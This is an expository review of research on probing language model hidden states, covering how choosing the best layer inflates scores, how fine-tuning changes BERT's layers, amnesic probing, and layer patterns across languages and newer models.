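*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested how much a probe relied on prompt length. The probe used the hidden-state vector at the last token of a programming problem to predict whether a language model's first solution would pass the tests. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, presumably because longer problems tend to be harder. Di Cicco then fitted a line relating each dimension of the vectors to prompt length and subtracted its prediction. The AUC fell only to 0.842, so most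 of the signal did not depend linearly on length.

*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 models for facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter or how many different letters it contains. Longer words usually have more different letters, so a probe can often predict the count from length alone. The study could measure the counting tasks only after sampling words so that such shortcuts carried no information about the answer.

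They also found that the position of the vector matters. When the word appeared in a sentence with no question, a linear probe on the word's own tokens predicted its length no better than a baseline that used only which letters the word contained (a difference of 0.003 in accuracy). Searching for the best layer at that position would not have found a useful one. At the end of a prompt with three worked examples and a question about the word's length, the probe beat the baseline by 0.383.

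### How choosing the best layer inflates its score

Picking the layer with the highest test score, and then reporting that score, makes the result look better than it is. Suppose all 12 layers of a model would name 79 percent of preposition roles correctly in the long run. On a test set of 456 prepositions, each layer's measured accuracy varies around 79 percent with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{456}} \approx 0.019$$

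or 1.9 percentage points. The highest of 12 independent scores lies 1.63 standard deviations above the true value on average, so the best layer would look 3.1 points better than it is. Real layers tend to fail on the same examples, which makes the error smaller. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected excess is

$$c_L \, \sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $c_L$ is 1.63 for 12 layers and 1.95 for 24. With a correlation of 0.9, the excess is about 1.0 point for 12 layers and 1.2 for 24.

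The best-layer scores of Liu and colleagues have this bias because each is the highest in their list of layer scores. The fixed-layer loss has it too, because it is the best-layer score minus the fixed layer's score. An average loss as small as layer 9's 0.18 could be mostly noise.

Acharya and colleagues measured how much choosing the peak layer inflates accuracy. They divided each task's data into three parts and chose the layer for each part from results on the other two. Choosing the peak layer instead would have raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task.

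Di Cicco used nested cross-validation with 50 rounds. Each round set aside a random fifth of the 444 programming problems as a test set, used cross-validation on the rest to choose a layer, and then scored a probe on that layer once on the test set. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 rounds, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, and the other five candidates shared the remaining 13. In a separate comparison, the eight candidates' average cross-validation AUCs all lay between 0.873 and 0.878. The AUC is therefore well established, but these results would not support a claim that layer 30 is the best.

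According to *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), researchers commonly use a fixed middle layer or try only a few candidates, such as layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 of a 32-layer model. Trying fewer layers reduces inflation but increases the risk of missing a good one.

### Testing a layer on a task that did not choose it

Nested cross-validation gives a fair score for one task. Whether a layer will transfer to a new task is a different question, and to answer it researchers have to choose the layer without the new task's labels. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) does this for detecting false answers. With one of six question-answering datasets held out, the method selects

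$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell} \; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{AUC}_s(\ell)$$

where the sum runs over the $S = 5$ other datasets and uses only their validation data. The layer then stays fixed for every experiment on the held-out dataset.

For a suite of different tasks, the same idea gives this procedure:

1. Set one task aside.
2. On the development data of the other tasks, find the layer with the lowest average fixed-layer loss.
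3. Train a probe on that layer for the held-out task, and score it once on the test data.
4. Do the same with each of the other tasks held out in turn.
5. Repeat everything with new random seeds, and report how often each layer wins as well as the scores.

The seeds should change the data split as well as the probe's initial weights, since a linear probe ends up nearly the same wherever it starts.

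The published BERT-base scores give only a rough idea of the outcome because they are test scores. Whichever of the eight tasks is held out, choosing a layer using the other seven gives layer 9, with an average loss of 0.18 points on the held-out task. In BERT-large, choosing a layer using all eight tasks gives layer 17, which loses 5.21 points on coreference. Holding out each task in turn cannot prevent a failure like that, but it would reveal it if the suite contains a task like coreference.

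A layer can also fail to transfer when only the dataset changes. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) searched for the best layer for detecting false answers in three sizes of the Qwen3 model. At one of the two token positions it tested, the median best layer was 58 percent of the way up the network for trivia questions, 69 percent for school mathematics and 83 percent for medical exam questions. In a 36-layer model, that range runs from layer 21 to layer 30.

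## What layer scores say about a fine-tuned model

A layer profile describes a frozen model, and fine-tuning changes the layers it describes. In BERT, fine-tuning often doesn't depend most on the layers that had high probe scores beforehand, so the profile is often not a useful guide to fine-tuning. Probe scores can still help in choosing between whole models.

### Replacing layers with random weights

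Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with random weights in its upper six layers as one case of a method called partial reinitialisation. For each choice of layers to keep, they compared the fine-tuned score with the scores of the full pretrained model and a model with random weights in all 12 layers. They drew the random weights from the same distribution as BERT's original starting weights and kept the word embeddings at their pretrained values throughout. Unlike deleting layers, this method keeps the network the same size, and the residual stream lets the model learn during fine-tuning to ignore a harmful random block.

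In the main experiment, the researchers kept the first $k$ layers and randomised the rest, for every $k$ from 0 to 12. They then fine-tuned on samples of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples, except for grammatical acceptability, which has only 8,500. The first six layers helped despite their near-chance probe scores, and in nearly every setting they helped more when there was more data. A large dataset may let the network relearn what the middle and later layers did, while a small one leaves it dependent on the processing already there. The gains matched the probe scores better on the smallest samples, so a layer profile is a better guide for someone with a few hundred labelled examples than for someone with 50,000.

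Tamkin and colleagues then tested blocks of three neighbouring layers, using 5,000 examples. They randomised one block and kept everything else to see whether the block was necessary, and kept one block and randomised everything else to see whether it was sufficient. Almost all the benefit for judging whether a passage answers a question came from the first four layers. Accuracy on sentiment fell most when the middle layers were randomised, and the effects on acceptability were spread more evenly across layers. They conclude that layers with high probing scores are neither necessary nor sufficient for high accuracy after fine-tuning.

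The first half of that conclusion is well supported. However, randomising any single layer made almost no difference, except for the first layer on the acceptability task. A small loss therefore shows that the rest of the model can make up for a missing layer, but it doesn't show that the layer does nothing.

The sufficiency test is less fair to the upper layers. A probe on layer 10 uses a representation computed by layers 1 to 10. When only layers 10 to 12 are kept, their input comes from nine random layers and looks nothing like the vectors they were trained on, so it would be surprising if they did well, whatever their probing scores. Keeping the first $k$ layers is a better match for a probe on layer $k$, because both use the same pretrained layers.

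In another experiment, the researchers kept all 12 pretrained layers but shuffled their order before fine-tuning. Average performance was not much better than with random weights, which shows how much the layers depend on each other.

### What fine-tuning changes

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding answers in a passage, and dependency parsing (finding and naming the grammatical links in a sentence). They used representational similarity analysis. For each layer, they took both models' vectors for the same 5,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair of tokens within each model, and correlated the two sets of cosines. A correlation of 1 means the tokens keep the same pattern of similarities after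 fine-tuning.

On Wikipedia sentences, the inference model had changed least. Even its second-to-last layer had a similarity of 0.84 to the original. The question-answering model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parser began to differ at layer 4 or 5.

Such a comparison cannot show which weights changed, because every layer's output includes the effects of all changes below it. Merchant and colleagues therefore also froze the lower layers and fine-tuned only the rest. A few trainable layers at the top were enough for natural language inference and question answering. Inference accuracy hardly fell unless they also froze the last two layers, and question answering got worse once three or fewer layers were trainable. Parsing was already getting worse when more layers than that were trainable.

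A parser has to find the grammatical links between words, whereas edge probing gives the probe the two words to label. This difference may explain why fine-tuning for parsing makes deeper changes to BERT, even though probes on the frozen model already label these links with an F1 of 95.45. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a tree takes additional layers. They also trained their parser for 20 passes through the data, when a few are usual for fine-tuning, and this could have contributed to the deeper changes.

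After fine-tuning, a probe could still recover most of the linguistic information. Across the eight edge-probing tasks, the question-answering model's largest loss was 2.90 points, on semantic roles. The parser gained 4.35 points on labeling phrases and lost 2.53 on relations. Merchant and colleagues call these effects comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was about 0.7 points. This is true of most of the changes but not the largest. They found that the inference and question-answering models had changed much more on text from their own training tasks than on Wikipedia. Probes that use other text may therefore underestimate how much fine-tuning changes a model on text from its target task.

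Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, measured the changes layer by layer. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, and trained linear probes on three SentEval tasks. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped:

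| Model | Fine-tuned on | Opening marker, layers 0–6 | Opening marker, layers 7–12 | Average of all tokens, layers 0–6 | Average of all tokens, layers 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | acceptability | +0.07 | +4.73 | +0.23 | +1.45 |
| BERT | sentiment | −1.02 | −4.63 | −0.37 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | acceptability | +0.58 | +5.35 | +0.69 | +1.74 |
| RoBERTa | sentiment | −2.41 | −7.22 | −0.23 | −4.87 |
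| ALBERT | acceptability | +1.55 | +3.39 | +0.26 | +0.66 |
| ALBERT | sentiment | −1.94 | −5.15 | −0.70 | −2.73 |

The upper layers changed more in every row. ALBERT's results suggest that this is partly because changes accumulate from layer to layer. Its layers share their weights, so fine-tuning cannot alter the upper ones alone, but the amount of change still grows with depth.

The gains on word order after acceptability training may not mean that the models learned anything new about it. The gains are much smaller when the probe gets the average of all tokens, and they rarely raise scores above those of the pretrained model with that average. In RoBERTa, attention from the opening marker spread over more of the sentence in the last three layers after fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues therefore suggest that the marker's vector may have gathered information that other tokens already carried.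 The losses after sentiment training are just as hard to interpret, because a lower score on a linear probe could mean that information is gone or only that it is harder to extract.

### When frozen features are enough

If fine-tuning mostly adjusts a few layers, frozen vectors should sometimes do as well as a fine-tuned model. Peters and colleagues compared the two approaches and found similar scores on several tasks. Frozen BERT-base scored 92.2 on named entity recognition and fine-tuned BERT-base scored 92.4. On sentiment the scores were 93.0 and 93.5, and on inference both were 84.6. Fine-tuning was clearly better at detecting paraphrases and at rating how similar two sentences are, where it scored 87.1 on the STS Benchmark and the frozen model scored 82.9.

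Peters and colleagues attribute this to similarity between tasks. BERT's pretraining included judging pairs of passages, which gives fine-tuning a good starting point for other judgements about pairs. ELMo had no such training, and on sentence pairs its fine-tuned version did worse than its frozen one. They acknowledge architecture as another possible cause, since BERT's transformer can relate every word of one sentence to every word of the other in each layer, and ELMo's LSTM cannot.

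Frozen features performed about as well as fine-tuned ones only because the network on top of them was large. On the development set for named entity recognition, frozen ELMo scored 95.5 with a bidirectional LSTM followed by a CRF, which chooses the labels of a sentence jointly. Without the LSTM, it scored 91.9. Fine-tuned ELMo needed only the CRF to reach 95.1, or 95.5 with gradual unfreezing of its layers. A linear probe's score is therefore a poor estimate of how well frozen features can perform, and an even worse estimate of how well a fine-tuned model can.

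Peters and colleagues also probed BERT for four downstream tasks before and after fine-tuning it on each one. Fine-tuning improved the probe's score at every layer, including the lower ones that hardly changed in the similarity analysis. A change that is small relative to the whole vector can still matter for the task, especially on the task's own text.

### Predicting fine-tuned scores

Probe scores might predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning, even if they cannot identify the layers that fine-tuning needs. This would save a lot of computing. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022), fine-tuning on six tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of sentence classification tasks, took about 30 GPU hours. Probing all 12 layers on seven SentEval tasks took 0.7 GPU hours and 1.3 hours on a CPU.

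Zhu and colleagues started with five pretrained models: RoBERTa, its multilingual version, ALBERT, DeBERTa and XLNet. To get more data points, they damaged the first four by training them on scrambled Wikipedia text for 500 to 6,000 steps, which produced 20 corrupted versions and 25 models in all. Seven probing tasks at 12 layers gave each model 84 probe accuracies. A linear regression then predicted the fine-tuned score from three of these, and the researchers compared its error with that of a regression on random numbers:

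$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{probes}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{random}}}$$

Root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a prediction's error. It fell by 42 percent for recognising entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), 48 percent for paraphrases and between 73 and 81 percent for the other four tasks.

These figures look better than they should, because Zhu and colleagues tried all 95,284 combinations of three probe accuracies and reported the best one for each task. They don't describe a similar search for the random numbers. By a rough calculation, if 25 models each had 84 independent random numbers in place of probe accuracies, the best three columns would typically explain more than half of the variance in the scores, which cuts the error by about a third. Cross-validation, which the researchers used, doesn't remove this advantage if the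 same cross-validated error is also used to choose the best combination. The results for entailment and paraphrases are therefore not very impressive, but the other four are well above what a search through random numbers would be likely to give.

The choice of models is a bigger problem. Twenty of the 25 are damaged copies, and damage presumably lowers both probe accuracy and fine-tuned scores. A regression could therefore do well by measuring how damaged a model is, even if it couldn't rank two undamaged models. Zhu and colleagues checked whether the damaged copies were still recognisable as versions of the same model. No combination of three probe accuracies identified the original model more than 8 percent of the time, while always answering "RoBERTa" would be right 24 percent of the time. They took this as evidence that the 25 models are sufficiently distinct. But with so many combinations,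 some should beat the constant guess by luck, so the test may be faulty. The result also doesn't address whether the regression measures damage.

The selected accuracies also do not show which layers are needed for fine-tuning. Probes for tree depth and for the number of the object were informative about all six tasks at layer 1, but in BERT-base these two properties are easiest to extract at layers 6 and 7. These findings are compatible because a layer helps the prediction if its score varies between models in step with their fine-tuned scores. If every model scored 90 percent at a layer, that layer would not help the prediction.

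The selection is also unstable. When Zhu and colleagues trained the probes on 400 examples per class instead of 1,200, the average reduction was about the same (68 percent compared with 66), but only two of the 18 selected accuracies were unchanged.

### Ranking models before fine-tuning

Garbas, Ploner and Akbik (2024) ran a more realistic test in *Choose Your Transformer*. They fine-tuned 20 publicly available models on three text classification tasks and three named entity tasks, searching for good training settings each time. They then measured how well the fine-tuned scores correlated with four estimates that need little compute, all calculated from frozen vectors.

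Two of the estimates were a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each example like the training examples closest to it. The third was the H-score:

$$H = \mathrm{tr}\big(\mathrm{cov}(h)^{-1}\, \mathrm{cov}(\bar{h}_y)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the vector of an example, $\bar{h}_y$ is the average vector of all examples with its label $y$, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is high when the averages for different labels are far apart relative to the overall spread of the vectors. Garbas and colleagues used a version that stays numerically stable when there are many dimensions and few examples.

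The fourth estimate, LogME, assumes a linear map $w$ from the vectors $F$ to the labels $y$. Instead of finding the best map, as a probe does, it averages over all possible ones:

$$p(y \mid F) = \int p(y \mid F, w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

The score is the logarithm of this probability. Averaging guards against overfitting, because a model scores low if only a few finely adjusted maps predict the labels.

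The choice of layer turned out to matter more than the choice between the better estimates. These are the correlations with fine-tuned scores, averaged over the six tasks:

| Estimate | Last layer | Average of all layers' vectors | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.60 | 0.84 | not tested |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| H-score | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| LogME | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

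The last layer did badly partly because in models such as ELECTRA it is poorly suited to named entities, although earlier layers do better. Garbas and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can still use features from the earlier layers, since the residual stream carries them to the last layer. Averaging the layers accounts for this, unlike scoring only the frozen last layer, and requires no search for the best layer.

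This is the best evidence that scores from frozen layers are informative about fine-tuned models. People might actually use these 20 models, and the recommended method doesn't select among thousands of combinations. It is also quick. For BERT-base on news entities, the H-score on averaged layers took 60 seconds, while fine-tuning took 2,419. However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked model is the best, because a few very weak models can raise the correlation even if the order among the strong ones is wrong. The method also ranks models, so it doesn't show which layers to keep or freeze.

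### Information that a model holds but does not use

Probe scores can also be misleading about fine-tuning because a model may contain information that plays no part in its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders on inference data in which a particular property could not help. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help to decide whether one sentence followed from the other. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects, and trained comparison encoders on the same number of ordinary pairs.

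The encoders were LSTMs and a sum of word vectors. For an LSTM that averages over the words, a probe recovered tense with 82.79 percent accuracy when the LSTM was trained on past-tense pairs and 82.93 percent when it was trained ordinarily. Guessing gives 50 percent. Across the experiment, making a property useless lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same LSTM on the full dataset with random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48 to 61.40 percent. Fine-tuning BERT raises the same problem on a larger scale, since a probe on the fine-tuned model may find information that came from pretraining. The experiment has two limits. An automatic parser sorted the sentences, and its tense labels agreed with SentEval's only 89 percent of the time, so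 some sentences in other tenses probably remained. The training also gave the encoders no reason to discard tense. The experiment therefore shows that models can retain information that isn't useful for their task, but not that they ignore information that would help.

To find out whether a model uses a property, one can remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT-base. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed the directions it relied on from every vector. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the new vector is

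$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\, w$$

so that $w \cdot h' = 0$ and the probe has nothing left to read. A new probe may still find the property in other directions, so they repeated the procedure until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicted words from what remained of the vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

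At the last layer, with all words visible in the input, BERT predicted the word at each position correctly about 94 percent of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 76.00 | 738 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
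| Broad parts of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 133 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always giving the most common answer, but removing this information doesn't harm word prediction. Removing information about broad parts of speech does, lowering accuracy by nearly 28 points more than the random control. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical links are important, but the evidence for this is weak because the procedure removed 738 of 768 directions, and BERT could predict few words after losing that many, whichever directions they were.

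"Amnesic Probing" reports that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Phrase boundaries had high probe scores but mattered little for word prediction, so a high score doesn't imply that the model uses the property at that layer.

Elazar and colleagues then removed properties from lower layers and ran the remaining layers as usual. With all words visible, probes could extract broad parts of speech at every layer with over 80 percent accuracy, but removing them hurt performance most at layer 11, lowering it by 41 points. When they masked the word that BERT had to predict, removal mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes found the parts of speech accurately only towards the top. The probe scores would not have identified the layers that mattered most in either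 case.

The first of these results is harder to interpret because a removal at layer 11 leaves only one layer to repair the damage. When the researchers removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The information had evidently survived in a form that a linear probe could not read. With masked words, after a removal at layer 2, later probes reached only 33 to 42 percent accuracy, close to the 32 percent from always guessing the most common label. The evidence that early layers matter for masked words is therefore more convincing.

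Removing directions to erase part of speech may also erase information that correlates with it. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels and retrained the output layer. Word prediction recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 74 percent for grammatical links. Even full recovery is hard to interpret, because adding labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points when they had removed no directions.

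*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) modifies the encoded information instead of deleting it. This test is more specific because it checks whether the model's prediction changes in the direction that the new value implies. Both kinds of intervention test what a model uses for its present task. A property that BERT does not use to predict words could still become useful after fine-tuning on a different task.

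## Whether the patterns hold in other and newer models

Most layer-by-layer results concern English text and either ELMo or BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in language models, finds that research has focused too heavily on English and BERT. Most studies of other languages and newer models find that the last layer is a poor default, but they differ on how much accuracy is lost by using it. The depth of the best layer also varies from model to model.

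### Dutch and multilingual BERT

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) tested whether BERT's layer pattern depends on English. It compared two 12-layer models on Dutch text: BERTje, a BERT trained only on Dutch, and multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Both were tested with edge probing on four tasks: part-of-speech tagging, labelling grammatical relations, recognizing named entities and resolving coreference. The first two tasks each used two datasets, one from Wikipedia and one from news.

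When probes used a scalar mix of all layers, the weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 and fell towards the top. Multilingual BERT's peak came earlier than BERTje's on all six datasets. BERTje's probes also gave more weight to layer 0, except on coreference. De Vries and colleagues attribute the layer 0 difference to multilingual BERT's vocabulary. Many languages share its word pieces, so a piece on its own reveals less about the word. They suggest that the vocabulary's large size also explains the earlier peak, because the model may have to start turning its vectors back into particular word pieces sooner.

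That suggestion fits the account by Voita and colleagues, in which the top layers of a masked-word model rebuild the identity of words. But it remains a guess, because the two models differ in training text as well as vocabulary. The mixing weights used as evidence also depend on the length of each layer's vectors. The curves looked much the same on Wikipedia and news text, which rules out an accident of one dataset but not a difference in vector lengths between the models, since that would affect the results on both datasets.

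The choice of layer mattered very little for some tasks. As de Vries and colleagues added layers to the mix, accuracy ranged only from 97.9 to 99.1 percent on named entities, but from 63.0 to 72.9 percent on coreference.

They then looked more closely at part-of-speech tagging, using 26 probes, one for each layer of each model, including layer 0. All 26 gave the correct tag for 85 percent of the 11,581 test words. On the remaining 1,720 words, scores for small, fixed classes such as pronouns and determiners rose over the first six layers and then stayed level. Scores for adjectives and adverbs fell in the later layers, and scores for verbs kept improving for longer than scores for nouns. In the second half of both models, the probes mistook nouns for adjectives more often than in the first half, but verbs for determiners less often.

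A single tagging score per layer therefore averages over several different profiles. The predicted tag for an individual word can also change from layer to layer. In one sentence, probes on the bottom and top layers of both models tagged the Dutch word "maar" ("but") correctly, while probes on BERTje's layers 4, 5 and 10 and on multilingual BERT's layers 3 to 7 labelled it an adverb.

De Vries and colleagues conclude that anyone using frozen vectors should combine several layers instead of picking the best one. The errors suggest that probes on different layers get different words right. However, retraining a probe on the same layer would also change some of its answers, so selecting words that at least one of 26 probes got wrong will pick up many chance errors. In the original ELMo experiments, a learned mix of layers beat the last layer by only half a point on question answering, so the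 benefit of combining layers may be small.

### Seven languages and three kinds of encoder

*Multilingual Probing of Deep Pre-Trained Contextual Encoders* (Ravishankar, Gökırmak and colleagues, 2019) is a broader comparison, covering English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Finnish. The researchers rebuilt nine of the ten SentEval probing tasks from Wikipedia text in each language. They used a small network with 50 hidden units to probe every layer of multilingual BERT, of XLM (a relative of BERT that also learns from pairs of translated sentences), and of a separate ELMo for each language.

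In ELMo, the clearest difference was between layer 0 and the layers above it, especially on detecting two swapped words. Layer 0 could not detect a swap because its vectors are context-free and the researchers averaged them over each sentence, which gives the same result for any word order. The two LSTM layers differed much less from each other, although sentence length was harder to extract from the higher one.

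BERT and XLM scored close to zero in every language at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. ELMo did far better on this task and also outperformed them on sentence length, tree depth and swapped words. Ravishankar and colleagues infer that recurrent networks retain low-level information better than self-attention does. The comparison doesn't support this well, because they represented a sentence in ELMo by the average of its word vectors, which includes every word, but in BERT by the opening [CLS] vector, which contains only what attention has copied into it. Jawahar and colleagues also used [CLS] vectors, and their probe on English BERT-base identified the word 69.8 percent of the time at layer 4, so self-attention doesn't make the task impossible. A probe with 50 hidden units may have been too small to choose among 1,000 answers.

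XLM did worse than the other encoders on almost every task. Ravishankar and colleagues suggest that training on translations made its vectors more alike across languages and removed details specific to each language. XLM trailed BERT by less on tasks closer to meaning, which fits their explanation, since meaning varies less between languages than grammar does. However, the version of XLM they tested had already been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Mosbach and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on a different task can lower probe scores in BERT's upper layers by several points, so XLM's low scores may have little to do with translation.

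None of these comparisons isolates the effect of language, because a model for a new language is also trained on different text and usually has a different vocabulary. But they make it unlikely that the rise and fall across BERT's layers is specific to English.

### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) probed 25 models in six languages. The models ranged from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model with about seven billion parameters. They tested for a word's lexical identity, which is the dictionary word that its different forms share ("play" for "plays" and "played"), and its inflection, which is its grammatical form, such as past tense or plural.

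Linear probes could extract inflection at every layer, but they extracted lexical identity best in the early layers and progressively less well in later ones. This decline agrees with Vulić and colleagues' word-similarity results for BERT and Voita and colleagues' results for next-word models. Nikolaou and colleagues' uniqueness proof implies that the deep layers of left-to-right models still determine the word, even where a linear probe can't extract it.

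The two tasks also differ in difficulty. Inflection has only a few categories, and the end of the word often reveals them, as "-ed" does in "played". A probe can therefore do well from layer 0 onwards, whatever the higher layers compute. Identifying the dictionary word is harder because the probe has to separate many more classes. Li and Subramani didn't separately examine identical forms with different functions, such as "play" in "to play" and "they play". Inflection depends on context in these cases, so one would expect the layers to differ most there.

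They also probed OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B at several points during pretraining. The results for inflection settled early in training, while those for lexical identity kept changing. A layer profile can therefore depend on how long a model has been trained, even if its architecture and data stay the same.

High accuracy at every layer does not mean that every layer encodes inflection in the same way, because researchers train a new probe for each one. Suppose they instead trained a probe on layer $\ell$ and applied it unchanged to a later layer $m$. In a model whose blocks add their updates to the residual stream, the vector at layer $m$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ plus the updates $u_{\ell+1}, \dots, u_m$, so the probe would compute

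$$W h^{(m)} + b = W h^{(\ell)} + b + W \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{m} u_j$$

The probe gives the same answers if the last term is small or shifts the scores of all labels equally. That is more likely between neighbouring layers than between layers 2 and 28, which are 26 updates apart. If the probe fails at the later layer, the information may still be there, in other directions that a new probe could find. Ordinary layer profiles can't distinguish a property encoded in the same directions throughout from one whose directions change between layers.

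Li and Subramani also tried steering, which means adding a vector to a layer's output to change a property such as inflection. In models whose middle layers compress their vectors into few dimensions, steering worked less well at those layers, although probe accuracy stayed high. So a property may be easy to decode with a linear probe at a layer where it is hard to change. Li and Subramani measured the effect of steering with a classifier and did not examine the text the model then generated, so this result does not show how much the model uses the information.

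### Syntax and meaning in newer models

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that large language models process syntax first and meaning afterwards, and reports that its geometric tests partly confirm this. Its list of probing studies includes the one by Niu and colleagues, who argued that the evidence for this order in BERT was weak.

A difference between surface and abstract properties has better support. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1, probes scored highly on a text's language and tense from the early layers. Scores on more abstract properties, such as whether a statement is true, rose until the middle layers. Results for Gemma-2 were similar, except on one abstract property that had looked nearly trivial for that model in an earlier check.

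The difference in depth could reflect how much of the input each task requires, so it does not establish a boundary between syntax and meaning. Identifying a text's language requires little grammar, and one verb can be enough to identify the tense. Judging whether a statement is true requires combining several words, usually with knowledge of the world. Slobodkin and colleagues found the same difficulty with coreference and parsing in BERT.

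### Compression in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues reported gains of 2 to 16 percent for middle layers, averaged over 32 MTEB tasks, a mix of classification, clustering and reranking. Their models included BERT, the left-to-right transformers Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which replaces attention with a kind of recurrence. They attribute the gains to compression, in which the middle layers keep the useful features of a text and discard noise.

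To measure compression, they use an entropy based on how the vectors spread over different directions. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one token's vector in each row, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along one of their main directions. Dividing by the total gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and the entropy is

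$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If the vectors spread equally over four directions, the entropy is 2 bits. If one direction has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.24 bits, and the vectors count as highly compressed. Skean and colleagues compute this entropy for the tokens within one text and for a whole dataset, using one average vector per text. Their other measures include how sharply the vectors turn from one token to the next and how much they change when a few characters of the text change.

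In autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, entropy dropped in the middle of the network, a pattern that Skean and colleagues call a compression valley. The measures changed strongly with depth in Pythia and Mamba but stayed more stable in BERT. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective is the main cause, and they found the same valley in image models trained autoregressively. Mamba's results suggest that self-attention is not the cause, since Mamba has none. But BERT differs from Pythia in training text and reading direction as well as objective, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters.

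The link from compression to better task scores is weaker. One of the theorems that Skean and colleagues give states that

$$\log N - \text{InfoNCE} \;\le\; I(X;Z) \;\le\; H(Z)$$

The InfoNCE loss is low when the vectors of two slightly altered copies of a text are closer to each other than to the vectors of other texts. $N$ is the number of texts, $I(X;Z)$ is the information that the vectors carry about the texts, and $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the vectors over the dataset. A very low loss therefore requires high entropy. The theorem doesn't imply that vectors with high entropy have a low loss, and it doesn't cover downstream labels such as sentiment or topic.

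It also seems to conflict with the idea that compression helps. Another of their theorems implies that strong compression within each text limits how far apart different texts can be. To resolve this, Skean and colleagues propose that some compression removes noise but too much destroys information. That is plausible, but without a way to calculate the right amount in advance, the account could fit a peak at almost any depth.

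A layer can also have low entropy without having discarded any noise. For example, the four vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have an entropy of 1 bit. If a layer adds a third coordinate of 10 to each vector, the entropy falls to 0.09 bits, because nearly all the squared length now lies in one direction. The layer has discarded nothing, and a linear probe can ignore the new dimension. Timkey and van Schijndel found dominant dimensions of this kind in several models, so a valley in entropy could partly reflect one or two large dimensions. To show that compression causes the better scores, researchers would have to change a layer's compression without changing anything else, and then test the layer again.

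### Reading from inside a block

Layer-wise studies usually take the residual stream at the end of each transformer block, but a block also produces several other vectors on the way. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, probed eight of them. In a typical recent model, the steps are:

1. Normalise a copy of the residual stream, which brings the vectors to a standard scale.
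2. Apply self-attention to that copy.
3. Add the result to the residual stream.
4. Normalise a copy of the updated residual stream.
5. Put that copy through a feedforward network, which consists of a linear map to a longer vector, a nonlinear function and a linear map back.
6. Add the result to the residual stream.

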